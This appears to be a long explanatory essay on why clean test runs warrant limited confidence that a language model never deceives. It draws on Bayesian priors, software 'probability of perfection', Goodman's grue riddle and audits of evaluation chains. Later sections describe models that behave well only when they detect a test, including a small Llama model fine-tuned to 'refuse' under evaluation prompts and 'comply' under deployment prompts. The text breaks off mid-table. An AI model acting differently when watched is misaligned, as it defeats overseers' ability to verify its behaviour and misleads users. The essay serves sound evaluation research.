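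Jaakko Hintikka repaired Carnap's system in 1966 by letting the probabilities also depend on the number of different types seen so far. Suppose a grader sorts replies into honest, evasive and deceptive. If every reply so far has been honest, Hintikka's system gives some probability to the claim that all replies are honest. One evasive reply reduces that probability to zero, but the system still gives some probability to the claim that no reply is deceptive.

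For a model that samples its outputs, a deception rate of "zero" has to mean a negligible rate. The positive prior should therefore go to a slightly weaker claim, such as that the rate is too low to produce even one deception in the planned uses. This change makes little difference to the calculations.

### Why the alternatives matter so much

Haldane's 50% prior is generous, so suppose the developer starts with only a 1% probability that the rate of deception is zero. If the other 99% is spread uniformly over all possible rates, the clean run multiplies the odds on the claim by 10,001, raising them from 1 to 99 to about 101 to 1. The posterior probability is then 99%.

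Now suppose that the model, if it deceives at all, does so once in 100,000 uses. A model like that passes 10,000 tests 90% of the time, so the clean run multiplies the odds by only 1.1. The posterior is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.905) ≈ 1.1%

The developer has run the same tests and started with the same confidence in the claim. Only the assumption about how a deceptive model would behave differs.

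| Rate of deception if it is not zero | Chance of 10,000 clean tests at that rate | Posterior probability that the rate is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 99.6% |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.01% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 2.7% |
| Equally likely in each tenfold band from 1 in 100 million up to 1 | 47% | 2.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 1.1% |

The priors in the two rows with a spread of rates could both be taken to represent ignorance. Yet the one that treats equal differences in the rate alike gives a posterior of 99%, while the one that treats equal ratios alike gives 2.1%.

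Wagenmakers and colleagues give a formula for alternatives with failure rates mostly close to zero. If the typical failure rate under these alternatives is about one in α, the Bayes factor for the exceptionless claim after n clean tests is n/α + 1. Clean tests therefore provide little evidence until their number is large compared with α. If the only alternative is a failure rate of one in 100,000, the developer needs about 920,000 clean tests to raise the claim's probability from 1% to 99%, or about 92 million if that rate is one in 10 million.

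The uniform prior is hard to defend as a description of a trained language model. It implies that a model that deceives at all has an even chance of deceiving in more than half of its conversations, and only a one in 1,000 chance of deceiving in fewer than one in 1,000. Developers would normally notice and train away such frequent deception before the final evaluation, so the realistic alternatives are mostly low rates. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, warn engineers about the same prior. It assumes that faulty software fails half the time on average, which looks cautious but makes confidence rise much too fast. Software that bad would fail almost at once, so a few successful runs are enough to dismiss most of the alternatives.

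### Perfection and high reliability

Some software engineers assess the positive prior itself, which they call the probability of perfection. *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) defines a perfect program as one that will never fail in a specific operating environment, however long it runs. A program that is only highly reliable will eventually fail if people use it enough.

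Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, express the connection as an equation. The probability that a program survives T uses is

P(survives T uses) = P(perfect) + P(imperfect) × P(no failure in T uses, if imperfect)

The second term falls towards zero as T grows, but the first stays the same, so the chance of survival cannot drop below the probability of perfection. In one of Bertolino and Strigini's examples, a critical system in a popular car model is used on three billion trips, and even a failure probability of one in a billion per trip leaves a 5% chance of no failures. If an engineer could justify a 90% probability that the system is perfect, the chance of no failures would be at least 90%.

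A claim of perfection, unlike a failure rate, also continues to hold when the mix of demands changes, provided that the range of demands and the correct responses stay the same. For an AI developer, this would remove much of the worry about whether the tests match the deployment distribution.

It is hard to justify a specific probability that a program will never fail. Bertolino and Strigini think a probability above 90% is plausible for a program with a very simple job, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, if it has few lines of code and engineers have checked it thoroughly. They also find it plausible when the claim covers just one kind of failure and someone has formally proved that the program cannot fail in that way. They consider the probability negligible for large products such as word processors.

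The record of a development process could be evidence too. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) describes two meanings of "probability of perfection". It can be an observer's degree of belief that a particular program is perfect, or the share of perfect programs among all those that a given process might produce. Under the second meaning, an assessor can learn from earlier products of the same process. But nobody knows that those products were perfect, only that they have not failed so far. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest settling for "quasi-fault-freeness", a failure rate so close to zero that it makes no practical difference.

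A large language model is closer in complexity to a word processor than to a threshold check, which is a reason not to assign a high prior probability to an exceptionless claim about its behaviour. If a developer's earlier models all turned out to deceive people occasionally, that record would also be evidence against a high prior for the claim that its next model never does. Evidence from a model's design and training could support a higher one, but behavioural tests alone cannot supply the prior.

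A program that is very likely to be perfect could still be very bad if it is imperfect. Bertolino and Strigini mention the guidance system of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission. A single realistic test would have revealed it. They therefore recommend some testing even for programs that are probably perfect.

One genuine failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo see this as a strength of the approach, because it matches what happens when a trusted critical system fails. Engineers take it out of service and look for the fault. A repaired system is a new product and needs a new prior, as does a retrained model.

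### The worst prior an assessor has not ruled out

Few assessors can state a full probability distribution over failure rates, and the table above shows how much the result depends on its shape. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and a mathematician finds the prior that fits them and gives the most pessimistic answer. The resulting figure is a guaranteed minimum for anyone who holds those beliefs, as long as the tests are independent and representative.

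Zhao and colleagues prove a result of this kind in their 2015 paper. The assessor gives a probability θ that the program is perfect and a probability x that its failure rate is y or higher. The remaining probability, 1 − x − θ, belongs to failure rates between zero and y. After n clean tests, the lowest possible posterior probability of perfection is

θ / (1 − x + x(1 − y)ⁿ)

The proof starts from the posterior, which is θ divided by the total probability of a clean run. The worst prior is therefore the one that makes a clean run most likely, by giving every imperfect program the lowest failure rate that the stated beliefs allow. This prior places probability x at a failure rate of exactly y, where it contributes x(1 − y)ⁿ. It places the remaining 1 − x − θ immediately above zero, where programs pass practically every test, so this probability contributes its full amount. Adding θ for the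 perfect program gives the denominator.

As n grows, x(1 − y)ⁿ approaches zero and the minimum approaches θ/(1 − x). Suppose the AI developer gives a 1% probability (θ) to perfection and a 50% probability (x) to a deception rate of at least one in 1,000 (y). The guaranteed minimum posterior probability of perfection then never exceeds 2%, however many tests the model passes. Tests can rule out high deception rates, but no number of them can distinguish a perfect model from one with an arbitrarily low rate.

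Zhao and colleagues found this disappointing and argued that no sensible assessor would hold the worst prior. An assessor might reasonably give a program a 50% chance of being perfect, but not a large chance of a failure rate just above zero and no chance of one slightly higher. The researchers therefore excluded such priors, and illustrated the effect with smooth, single-peaked curves from one standard family. With θ at 50%, x at 5% and y at one in 1,000, this restriction raises the guaranteed posterior after 10,000 clean tests from 53% to 84%. After 100,000 clean tests it is 98%. They insist that the assessor exclude such priors before seeing the test results, and admit that a regulator could reject the choice of family as too restrictive.

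The excluded prior is less strange for language models, since sampling can leave a tiny chance of deception in even the most honest one. But a developer has little reason to care whether such a model counts as perfect, as long as it is likely to get through its planned uses without deception.

Strigini and Povyakalo derive the worst case for that chance when the assessor states only the probability of perfection. They prove that the most pessimistic prior puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate, and they look for the rate that gives the worst result. That rate lies between the extremes, because the tests would have exposed a very high rate and a very low one would hardly ever cause a failure in use.

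For 10,000 clean tests, a million uses and a 1% prior, the worst rate is about one in 110,000. A model with that rate has a 91% chance of passing all the tests and almost no chance of completing the million uses without deception. The guaranteed chance of a million uses without deception is 1.1%. The alternative of one in 100,000 in the earlier calculation was therefore close to the worst possible.

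A higher prior probability of perfection raises the guaranteed chance of a million clean uses, but the tests still add little. A developer who starts at 50% gets a guaranteed chance of about 52%, and one who starts at 90% gets about 90.5%. The tests add more when there are about as many of them as uses. After a million clean tests, the guaranteed chance is 83% with a 50% prior and 18% with a 1% prior.

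Engineers can also apply the probability of perfection to only the simple part of a system. Zhao and colleagues describe a result by Littlewood and John Rushby about a system with two safety channels, which fails only if both channels fail. If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the simple one has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system's failure probability is at most about one in 100,000, provided the two uncertainties are independent. A language model could be the complex channel, and a short program that blocks payments above a fixed sum could be the simple one. Such a program could prevent some of the harm that a deceptive model might do, but it could not detect deception in general, because that task is too complex for a simple program.

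### Popper's refusal to assign probabilities

Popper agreed that universal laws have zero probability in an infinite universe, but he did not see this as a problem. A claim that forbids more is less probable, but also more informative and easier to refute. "This model never deceives anyone" rules out every instance of deception, which makes it both improbable and worth testing. In his view, scientists propose bold claims and try to refute them, and no number of passed tests makes a claim probable.

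Popper called a claim corroborated when it has survived serious attempts to refute it. The degree of corroboration depends on how severe the tests were, and a test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. If a model stayed honest in a hundred situations where a lie would help it complete its task, that might considerably corroborate the claim that it never deceives, whereas ten thousand honest answers to requests for recipes would hardly corroborate it.

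On this view, an evaluator may report that the claim has survived certain attempts to refute it, and that it has survived harder tests than the same claim about another model. The evaluator may not say that the claim is probably true or that it is 99% likely to hold for the next million uses.

The main objection, pressed by the philosopher Wesley Salmon, is that corroboration cannot guide decisions without induction. Corroboration is a record of past performance, but a regulator who approves a model is relying on its future behaviour. If past survival is a reason to expect future success, Popper is using the induction he rejected. If it isn't, the regulator has no reason to prefer a well-tested model to an untested one. Popper replied that acting on the best-tested theory is rational because no better option exists. That may be true, but it does not explain why we should expect the well-tested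 model to behave better. Popper's premise that universal claims must have a probability of zero is also open to challenge, since Jeffreys and Hintikka showed that the laws of probability do not require this.

### Induction to generic claims

Other philosophers accept induction but hold that observing many Fs that are G supports the generic claim that Fs are G, and usually not the claim that every F is G. This is called the generic view of induction.

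Inductive evidence always leaves exceptions possible, so it seems to fit a conclusion that tolerates exceptions better than one that doesn't. Suppose two campers hear that foxes in two distant parts of a park have raided campsites and taken only cold chicken sandwiches. The campers don't think every fox in the park likes chicken sandwiches, and they don't expect to meet the same foxes, but they can still reasonably leave the sandwiches at home. The best explanation for their decision is that they believe the park's foxes like chicken sandwiches, and a fox that ignored a sandwich would not refute that belief.

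Defenders of the generic view accept that background knowledge can sometimes justify a universal conclusion. Someone who has seen 35 striped South China tigers, and knows that only 35 to 40 live in the wild, may conclude that all of them are striped. A developer who has run 10,000 tests on a model and expects a million uses has much weaker grounds for a universal conclusion. On the generic view, evaluators could still assert that the model doesn't deceive, though not promise that there will be no exceptions, and users could treat its replies as honest unless something suggests otherwise.

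Generic claims are a poor basis for safety decisions because no fixed proportion of cases makes them true. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although most ducks don't, and "books are paperbacks" sounds wrong even if most books are. "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is acceptable although very few do, apparently because the danger makes the property important. If deception is similarly striking, a hundred serious cases in a million uses might justify saying "this model deceives people", while the other 999,900 uses would justify saying "this model gives honest answers". A regulator who allows at most one deception in 100,000 uses could not tell from either sentence whether the model meets that limit.

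## Why do the same test results support conflicting generalisations?

Whether the conclusion is a rate, a universal claim or a generic one, it applies a word that describes behaviour in the tests, such as "honest", to behaviour in later use. Other descriptions also fit the same 10,000 clean tests, and some lead to opposite predictions about the next million uses. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1940s and 1950s that this is true of any set of observations.

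### Green and grue

Goodman's example uses emeralds and a future date T, such as 1 January 2036. A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before T, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before T. Nothing has to change colour to be grue. A green emerald that a miner found last year is grue, and so is a blue one that stays buried until 2040.

Every emerald people have examined so far is green, and since they examined it before T, it is also grue. If these emeralds are a reason to conclude that all emeralds are green, then by the same reasoning they are a reason to conclude that all emeralds are grue. But the two conclusions conflict, because an emerald first dug up in 2040 would be green according to one and blue according to the other. Roberts (2014) points out in *Again With the Grue!* that this problem does not depend on emeralds, colours or the choice of date. A rule that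 allows people to extend any pattern they have observed therefore leads to conflicting predictions on every subject.

Hume asked why anyone should expect observed patterns to continue. Goodman's riddle remains even if we set that question aside, because observations always contain many patterns that cannot all continue.

Goodman argued that we can't dismiss grue as artificial just because its definition mentions a date and joins two colours with an "or". He introduced a companion word, "bleen". A thing is bleen if it is blue and someone observes it before T, or if it is green and nobody does. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define green as "grue if observed before T, and otherwise bleen", so to them "green" would be the artificial word.

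Richard Swinburne proposed a better test. A person can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but has to know the date to tell whether it is grue. This is a real difference between the two words, at least for humans, but it doesn't explain why unobserved emeralds should match observed ones in the properties that humans can recognise without knowing the date.

The riddle also threatens Donald Williams's defence of induction, which relies on counting samples. In most large samples of emeralds, the share that is green is close to the share in the whole population, but this is also true of the share that is grue. Roberts suspects that this is why so few philosophers took up Williams's argument, which appeared in 1947, just as the riddle was becoming known. He thinks the argument can be repaired, and that something other than the word "grue" is at fault in the grue inference. Scorzato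 (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, reports that after 70 years no solution is widely accepted.

### Goodman's answer and its cost

Goodman called a predicate (a word for a property) projectible if its observed instances support conclusions about unobserved ones. In his view, a predicate becomes projectible through entrenchment, which is its record of use in successful predictions. People have made many successful predictions with "green" and none with "grue", so they should expect emeralds to be green in 2040.

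On this account, warrant depends on the history of a language. People who had always spoken of grue and bleen would have as much warrant to expect blue emeralds as English speakers have to expect green ones. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, notes that for all we know the entrenched words reflect a historical accident. W. V. Quine had tried to avoid this dependence on accident by suggesting that evolution has fitted our sense of similarity to the world.

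A good record is itself an observed pattern. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland make this precise in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) by treating each past learning problem as a single observation. However many problems a learner has solved, every possible answer to the next one is still consistent with that record. Goodman could accept this because he wanted to explain which predictions people regard as legitimate, not to guarantee that they would come true. But a developer about to release a model also needs grounds for expecting predictions about its behaviour to come true.

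Image classifiers show that a category can be useful without being entrenched. In one case, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could see no difference, and a neural network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. As Buckner recounts, Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that networks trained only on altered images still did well on ordinary ones. The alterations must have contained patterns that people cannot see but that help to predict the label, whereas many researchers had assumed that such errors came from noise the network had memorised. A network that correctly labels every ordinary panda photograph in a test set may therefore be using a category for which no human language has a word, and only altered images would reveal how it differs from "panda".

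### "Saferous" models

Ebtekar and colleagues apply the riddle to AI safety. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training but fails at some point after release. They define "saferous" as safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. A developer who trains a model on safe responses is also training it on saferous ones, because during training they are the same responses.

The same ambiguity affects tests. Suppose that none of the 10,000 clean tests was longer than 100 replies. The results fit the claim that the model is honest, but also the claim that it is honest for 100 replies and deceptive after that. Both claims predict a clean run with certainty, so by Bayes' theorem the run cannot change the odds between them:

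P(honest | tests) / P(honest only up to 100 replies | tests) = P(honest) / P(honest only up to 100 replies)

A developer who starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of plain honesty still has those odds after 10,000 short tests or 58 million.

A random sample of real use would help test some of these rival generalisations. If 1% of uses run past 100 replies, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about 100 of them, and the chance that it contains none is practically zero. But nobody can sample next year's uses today, so even perfect sampling of current use can't rule out a generalisation that depends on the date. It usually won't rule out generalisations that depend on very rare conditions either.

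People have little reason to worry about grue emeralds, partly because nothing in an emerald can register the date. A language model often receives the date in its prompt, and its reply can depend on that date or on the length, language or subject of the conversation. Some saferous hypotheses have already turned out to be true. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do what its safety training was meant to prevent, and Ebtekar and colleagues observe that most jailbreak techniques can be seen as introducing a condition of this kind. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would be another example.

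### Are misaligned functions more probable because there are more of them?

The philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a much more drastic conclusion from Goodman's riddle. He argues that for every aligned function a language model might have learned, infinitely many misaligned ones fit the same evidence and behave differently only under conditions that have not yet occurred. No finite amount of testing can rule them out, and he thinks examining the model's internal workings doesn't help either. He concludes that nobody can reliably tell which function a model has learned, and that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment.

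A simple theorem in the paper by Ebtekar and colleagues gives a finite version of the count. If there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and an observer has seen the outputs for m of the inputs, then exactly

kⁿ⁻ᵐ

functions fit the observations. For any input not yet seen, equal numbers of these functions predict each output. If each of the developer's tests and each of the million uses can be either honest or deceptive, 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ functions fit the clean run. In half of them the model deceives someone in the very next use, and in only one is it honest throughout.

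The count is correct, but it yields a probability only if every function is equally likely. Under that assumption, observed cases provide no evidence about unobserved ones. After 10,000 clean tests, the chance that the next one is clean would still be 50%, whereas Laplace's rule gives 99.99%. If there are infinitely many functions, even the count is doubtful, because infinitely many harmless functions also fit the evidence, such as one describing a model that stays honest but stops using semicolons in 2031.

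The argument would also undermine every empirical science, including the computer science that explains how language models work. Infinitely many hypotheses fit everything that chemists have observed about aspirin, and most of them imply that it won't relieve headaches next year. If the number of hypotheses that fit the data made it probable that a model is misaligned, it would also make it probable that aspirin will stop working and that bridges will collapse. This seems to refute the claim about probability. Tests still cannot logically exclude every misaligned function, but observations cannot logically exclude every hypothesis on which aspirin stops working either.

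Arvan's defenders could reply that chemists know how aspirin works, and the date has no part in it, whereas nobody has a comparable account of what a large language model computes. They could add that its developers could train it only on cases they had. This is a better argument, but it now depends on facts about language models, which further research could change, rather than on the number of functions.

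### Does simplicity favour honesty?

"Honest" seems simpler than "honest for 100 replies and deceptive after that", and many people would prefer it for that reason. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into a prior probability. In his system, every hypothesis is a computer program that generates the observations, and a program that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of

2⁻ˡ, with l = ℓ

so each additional bit halves the weight. If stating the condition adds 20 bits, the saferous program begins with about a millionth of the weight of the plain one.

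Any single rival of this kind then has negligible weight, but 20 bits can distinguish about a million conditions, so together the rivals may have about as much weight as the plain program. A single clean test of 101 replies rules out every program that always deceives after the hundredth reply, so varied tests rule out more rivals than repeated ones.

A more serious difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with grue and bleen as basic terms, the program for "grue" is short and the one for "green" needs the additional condition. Supporters of Solomonoff's approach reply that any general-purpose language can imitate another using a translator of fixed length, so the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. But data can overcome a bad choice only if the hypotheses make different predictions, and before T the green and grue hypotheses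 make the same ones. Ebtekar and colleagues add that any prior can be presented as a preference for short descriptions in some code.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, has argued that complexity theory sheds light on Goodman's riddle. The relevant part is the theory of learning that Leslie Valiant founded in 1984, in which a learner commits to a limited class of hypotheses beforehand. If the class has N members and one of them fits m random examples perfectly, then with 95% confidence its error rate is at most about

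(ln N + 3) / m

If a single hypothesis chosen in advance fits all 10,000 examples, the bound on its error rate is 3 in 10,000. A class of hypotheses that includes a separate grue-like rule for every possible date is much larger, so it needs more evidence for the same bound. Committing to a class in advance prevents people from inventing a rule afterwards to fit the results.

Statistical learning theory doesn't determine which class of rules to choose. Ebtekar and colleagues show that if every verdict in a class of yes-or-no rules is reversed for cases after a time T, the new class has the same VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class is. According to this theory, the green rules and their reversed, grue counterparts are therefore equally easy to learn. The theory's error bound also requires examples from the same distribution as the later cases, and no example from before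 T represents the cases after it.

Scorzato describes an even more general trick, which combines all of any theory's assumptions into one symbol, Ξ, and writes the theory as Ξ = 0. Every theory then has a single, very short assumption. He proposes comparing theories only in formulations whose basic quantities can be measured directly, with a value and an ordinary margin of error, and he argues that grue fails this requirement. The requirement may well exclude grue and Ξ, but it is less effective against the rivals that a developer should worry about, because a grader can check "honest for the first 100 replies" as directly as "honest".

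Ebtekar and colleagues prefer accessible hypotheses to ones that are simple in an absolute sense. A hypothesis is accessible if a short program can produce it from all the information and languages a predictor already has. They prove that a rival can do substantially better than their ideal predictor only if the rival's code already contains additional information about the data. They admit that this does not ensure accurate predictions, only that no realistic method would be much better. The ideal predictor is also impossible to compute. The choice of language still matters, though it now depends on what the predictor already has, which is close to entrenchment.

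For a trained model, the relevant sense of "simple" is easy to learn in training, and only experiments can show which rules are simple in that sense. Ebtekar and colleagues cite early evidence that neural networks favour functions that smaller networks could also compute. This preference may make rules with bizarre conditions unlikely, but the easiest rule to learn can still be the wrong one. Image classifiers meant to distinguish water birds from land birds, for example, often rely on whether the background contains water.

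### Evidence that separates the rivals

Reynolds takes the more modest lesson from Goodman that evaluators should state exactly how they are extending a result and look for evidence against the alternatives. A high score on a legal test may show general legal reasoning, skill at answering questions about supplied texts, or familiarity with a certain style of question. All three explanations fit the test results, and more questions of the same sort would not distinguish between them. They lead to different predictions when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires a search for current law.

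Evaluators can get better evidence by sampling the new cases directly, deliberately varying a feature that might matter, or repeating the evaluation with new templates, systems or periods. Background knowledge helps them decide which features to vary. If the rival generalisation is that the model deceives in 5% of conversations longer than 100 replies, then 100 tests of that length have a 99.4% chance of revealing the deception, while another million short tests have no chance of revealing it.

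A developer usually needs several such steps, and different teams often supply the evidence for each. Reynolds argues that warrant for each step does not guarantee warrant for the whole chain. If C₁ and C₂ are two inferences and C₂ ∘ C₁ is the inference that runs them one after the other, then

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Sometimes results from different stages of a system can't be combined into a claim about its final output. Reynolds imagines a model that answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the texts, and lawyers who catch 99% of the invented citations in an application's drafts. Both figures could be right while a fifth of the final memos omit a decisive case, because neither study measured omissions.

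In other cases the steps fit together, but the combined estimate is still wrong. Suppose our developer adds a monitor that caught 90% of deceptive replies in a separate study of several models. The bound of 300 deceptions in a million uses then seems to imply at most 30 undetected ones. But the 90% is an average over all the models in that study. If the weaker models' deceptions were crude and those of the developer's model are subtle, the monitor might catch only 20% of them, and 240 could go undetected.

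To find such gaps, Reynolds proposes an audit that describes both ends of every step in five fields: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Suppose the developer wants to infer from its 10,000 clean tests that a shop can use the model as a sales assistant a million times without deceiving anyone. The record for that step might look like this:

| Field | The tests | The uses | Evidence that would connect them |
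|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Model with a neutral system prompt | Model with the shop's system prompt and email access | Tests of the complete sales assistant |
| Population | Conversations from 100 templates | Whatever customers ask | A random sample of customers' requests |
| Conditions | At most 100 replies | Some sessions with 1,000 replies | Tests of long sessions |
| Outcome | Grader detected no deception | No customer deceived | Careful human checks of the grader's verdicts |
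| Period | One version, in September | Six months, with updates | New tests after each update |

All five fields differ, so the claim about the shop is unresolved. Reynolds distinguishes unresolved claims from those that evidence has defeated. The tests may still support a narrower claim about more conversations from the same templates with the same model version. Once the fields match, the evaluator has to check that both studies rely on compatible assumptions, that they are as independent as they seem, and that the uncertainty of each result carries over to the next.

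The developer might also skip the long chain by testing the complete assistant on a random sample of the shop's own requests. That study can support a claim about the shop without showing that the original evaluation predicts anything. Reynolds calls this replacement and warns against citing such a study as confirmation of the earlier result.

A published average may not be detailed enough for an audit. Reynolds cites data from Zhang and colleagues, who added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median net change in the score was under one percentage point. Yet individual items typically moved by nearly seven points, and the gains and losses cancelled out. A developer who reports only an overall rate of deception could likewise hide a model's shift from harmless fibs about the weather to lies about refunds.

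The audit has limits, most of which Reynolds acknowledges. An evaluator can make a failing claim pass by narrowing it, and a completed record may rest on poor evidence. The paper's legal results are invented for illustration, and nobody has yet shown that audits lead to better decisions. The procedure also does not show which differences between the tests and actual use matter. A developer who has thought of long conversations can test them, but no one can test every difference, so developers must already have a view about which conversations are relevantly alike to decide which differences to leave out.

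## What happens if the model behaves differently when tested?

Nearly all tests differ from nearly all uses in that someone is testing the model. A model has evaluation awareness if its behaviour depends on cues that it is being tested. Many researchers use the term more loosely to mean the ability to tell tests from real use, but a model could have that ability and still behave the same in both. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. Of these three, only acting on it makes the test results misleading.

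### Fragile and strategic dependence

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes two sources of evaluation awareness. One is fragility, in which training has tied good behaviour to surface features that tests happen to share, such as a standard format. The other is strategic dependence, in which the model adjusts its behaviour to the test because it pursues different objectives in different contexts.

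Santos-Grueiro illustrates both with simulated agents that must cross a grid containing deadly lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, visible guardrails surround a bridge, but in deployment they are present only half the time. A fragile agent relies on the guardrails to steer and fails without them. A strategic agent prefers short routes, taking the safe path where it detects guardrails and cutting across the lava where it doesn't. In 100,000 runs under test conditions, the strategic agent failed 0.008% of the time and an agent that always avoids lava failed 0.009% of the time. Under deployment conditions, the strategic agent failed 48.4% of the time and the lava-avoiding agent 0.02%.

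Neither kind of dependence requires self-awareness or anything like a human intention, and test results alone don't show which kind is present. The difference probably matters for the remedy, because more varied training may fix a fragile model, while a strategic one could switch to whatever cues remain.

A model might also behave worse in a test than in deployment because it treats the test as a simulation in which its actions harm nobody. The evaluation would then overstate the danger.

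### A model that recognises 99% of its tests

Suppose a model recognises 99% of its tests and never deceives when it recognises one. It never mistakes a real use for a test, and it deceives in 1% of real uses and unrecognised tests. The chance that any one test shows deception is then 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If the developer runs 10,000 tests, there is about a 37% chance that none of them shows deception. The usual upper bound after such a result is 300 deceptions in a million uses, but this model would deceive about 10,000 times.

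If r is the share of tests that the model recognises and q is its rate of deception everywhere else, the chance that n tests are all clean is (1 − (1 − r)q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the rate of deception in use of about

q = 3 / (n(1 − r))

| Share of tests recognised | Unrecognised tests out of 10,000 | Deceptions in a million uses that a clean run allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 300 |
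| 90% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 30,000 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 300,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 1,000,000 |

A grader who missed 99% of deceptions would produce the same figures. A better grader would solve that problem, but wouldn't help when the model recognises a test and doesn't deceive anyone in it.

A model that deceives 1% of the time, whether or not it recognises a test, has practically no chance of passing 10,000 tests, so a clean run is still overwhelming evidence against it. A clean run is only weak evidence against the model that adapts to tests. A developer who gave that hypothesis a 10% probability beforehand should still give it about 4% afterwards. If the model recognised every test, the probability would stay at 10%.

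This is why evaluation awareness violates the assumption that the tests come from the deployment distribution. Tests can match real conversations in topic, language and length, but they still differ if every test contains a cue that real conversations lack. The trained dog in the barrel example biased the sample by choosing which balls to take. Here, testing changes the model's behaviour, as if drawing a ball changed its colour.

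### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro asks when test results can identify a model's alignment, meaning how it would behave across all possible interactions. An evaluation regime E is a finite testing procedure. It fixes a finite set H_E of interaction histories that the evaluator can observe, each of them a sequence of inputs and responses. A hypothesis θ specifies the model's behaviour in every possible history, including those outside H_E. It does so through a policy

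π_θ(a | h, z)

which is the probability of response a given the history h and a signal z. The signal stands for anything the model can detect that carries information about whether a test is under way.

Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are behaviourally equivalent under E if they give every possible set of test results D the same probability:

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D)

A hypothesis is verifiable under E if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it. The theorem has three assumptions:

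1. The evaluator observes behaviour only on the finite set H_E.
2. The hypotheses include some whose policies depend on the signal z.
3. At least two different hypotheses have policies that agree on H_E and diverge outside it.

So no behavioural test within E can distinguish those two hypotheses. Perfect compliance shows only that the model either complies everywhere or complies under test conditions and does something else elsewhere.

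To prove this, Santos-Grueiro writes the probability of a test history as a product over its steps, averaged over the possible signals. Each step contributes two factors, the probability of the evaluator's input and the probability of the model's response. The first doesn't depend on the hypothesis, and by assumption the second is the same for θ and θ′. The products are therefore equal, and so are the probabilities of any results or scores an evaluator could compute from the history.

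### What the theorem adds to ordinary underdetermination

The proof is valid, but the third assumption already contains nearly all of the conclusion, because an evaluator cannot distinguish two policies that agree on everything the evaluator can observe. The proof does not need the second assumption. When tests are short, a policy that is always honest and one that is honest for only 100 replies satisfy the third assumption, though neither is sensitive to testing. As mathematics, then, the theorem restates the underdetermination that Goodman illustrated with grue. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result rather than a universal impossibility, and relates it to familiar results in statistics and software testing.

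The third assumption is supported by the claim that large language models can represent a vast range of policies. The result depends on this claim, and Santos-Grueiro accepts that identification might become possible again for a severely restricted class of policies, such as one that cannot represent context. The claim is plausible, but like Arvan's count of misaligned functions, it shows only that a rival policy could exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Showing that evaluations cannot verify a universal claim about a model's behaviour therefore does not by itself show that they cannot warrant it.

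Evaluation awareness is a reason, which the proof does not use, to take seriously the rival hypothesis that the model behaves differently when tested. Evaluators who worry about long conversations can run long tests. But if the model's behaviour depends on whether it recognises that it is being tested, running more tests it can recognise will not show how it behaves otherwise.

The theorem's strict conclusion requires the two policies to agree for every signal that can occur during testing. The model that recognises 99% of its tests doesn't meet this condition, because it sometimes deceives in the other 1%, where an honest model would not. Running 30,000 tests would have a 95% chance of exposing it.

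A second result in the paper covers such intermediate cases. Let V be the largest possible difference between the probability of any response during testing and its probability in use. Let I(Z; R) be the information that the model's observations Z provide about R, which is whether it is in a test or in use. If tests and uses are equally common, then

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R))

If nothing a model observes distinguishes tests from real use, it cannot behave differently in the two. This is the theoretical case for realistic tests, but the guarantee has very strict requirements. For the formula to ensure that the two rates of deception differ by at most one in 1,000, the model's observations must carry no more than 0.0000005 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) of information about whether it is being tested. A cue that let the model guess this correctly 50.05% of the time would provide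 that much. However, the formula gives only the maximum difference, and a model may detect a strong cue without changing its behaviour.

### A small model with two policies

Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to show that real language models can have such policies. About 1,500 examples trained it to output the label "refuse" when the system prompt announced an evaluation and "comply" when it announced deployment. The labels stood in for full answers, so the model produced no harmful text. On user prompts it had not seen in training, it gave the right label every time under both of the original system prompts. Testers who used only the evaluation prompt would have seen the model refuse every time.

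Santos-Grueiro then reworded the two system prompts while keeping their meaning, and ran 2,880 further cases.

| Meaning of the reworded system prompt | "Refuse" | "Comply" | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Deployment | 501 | 1 | 938 |

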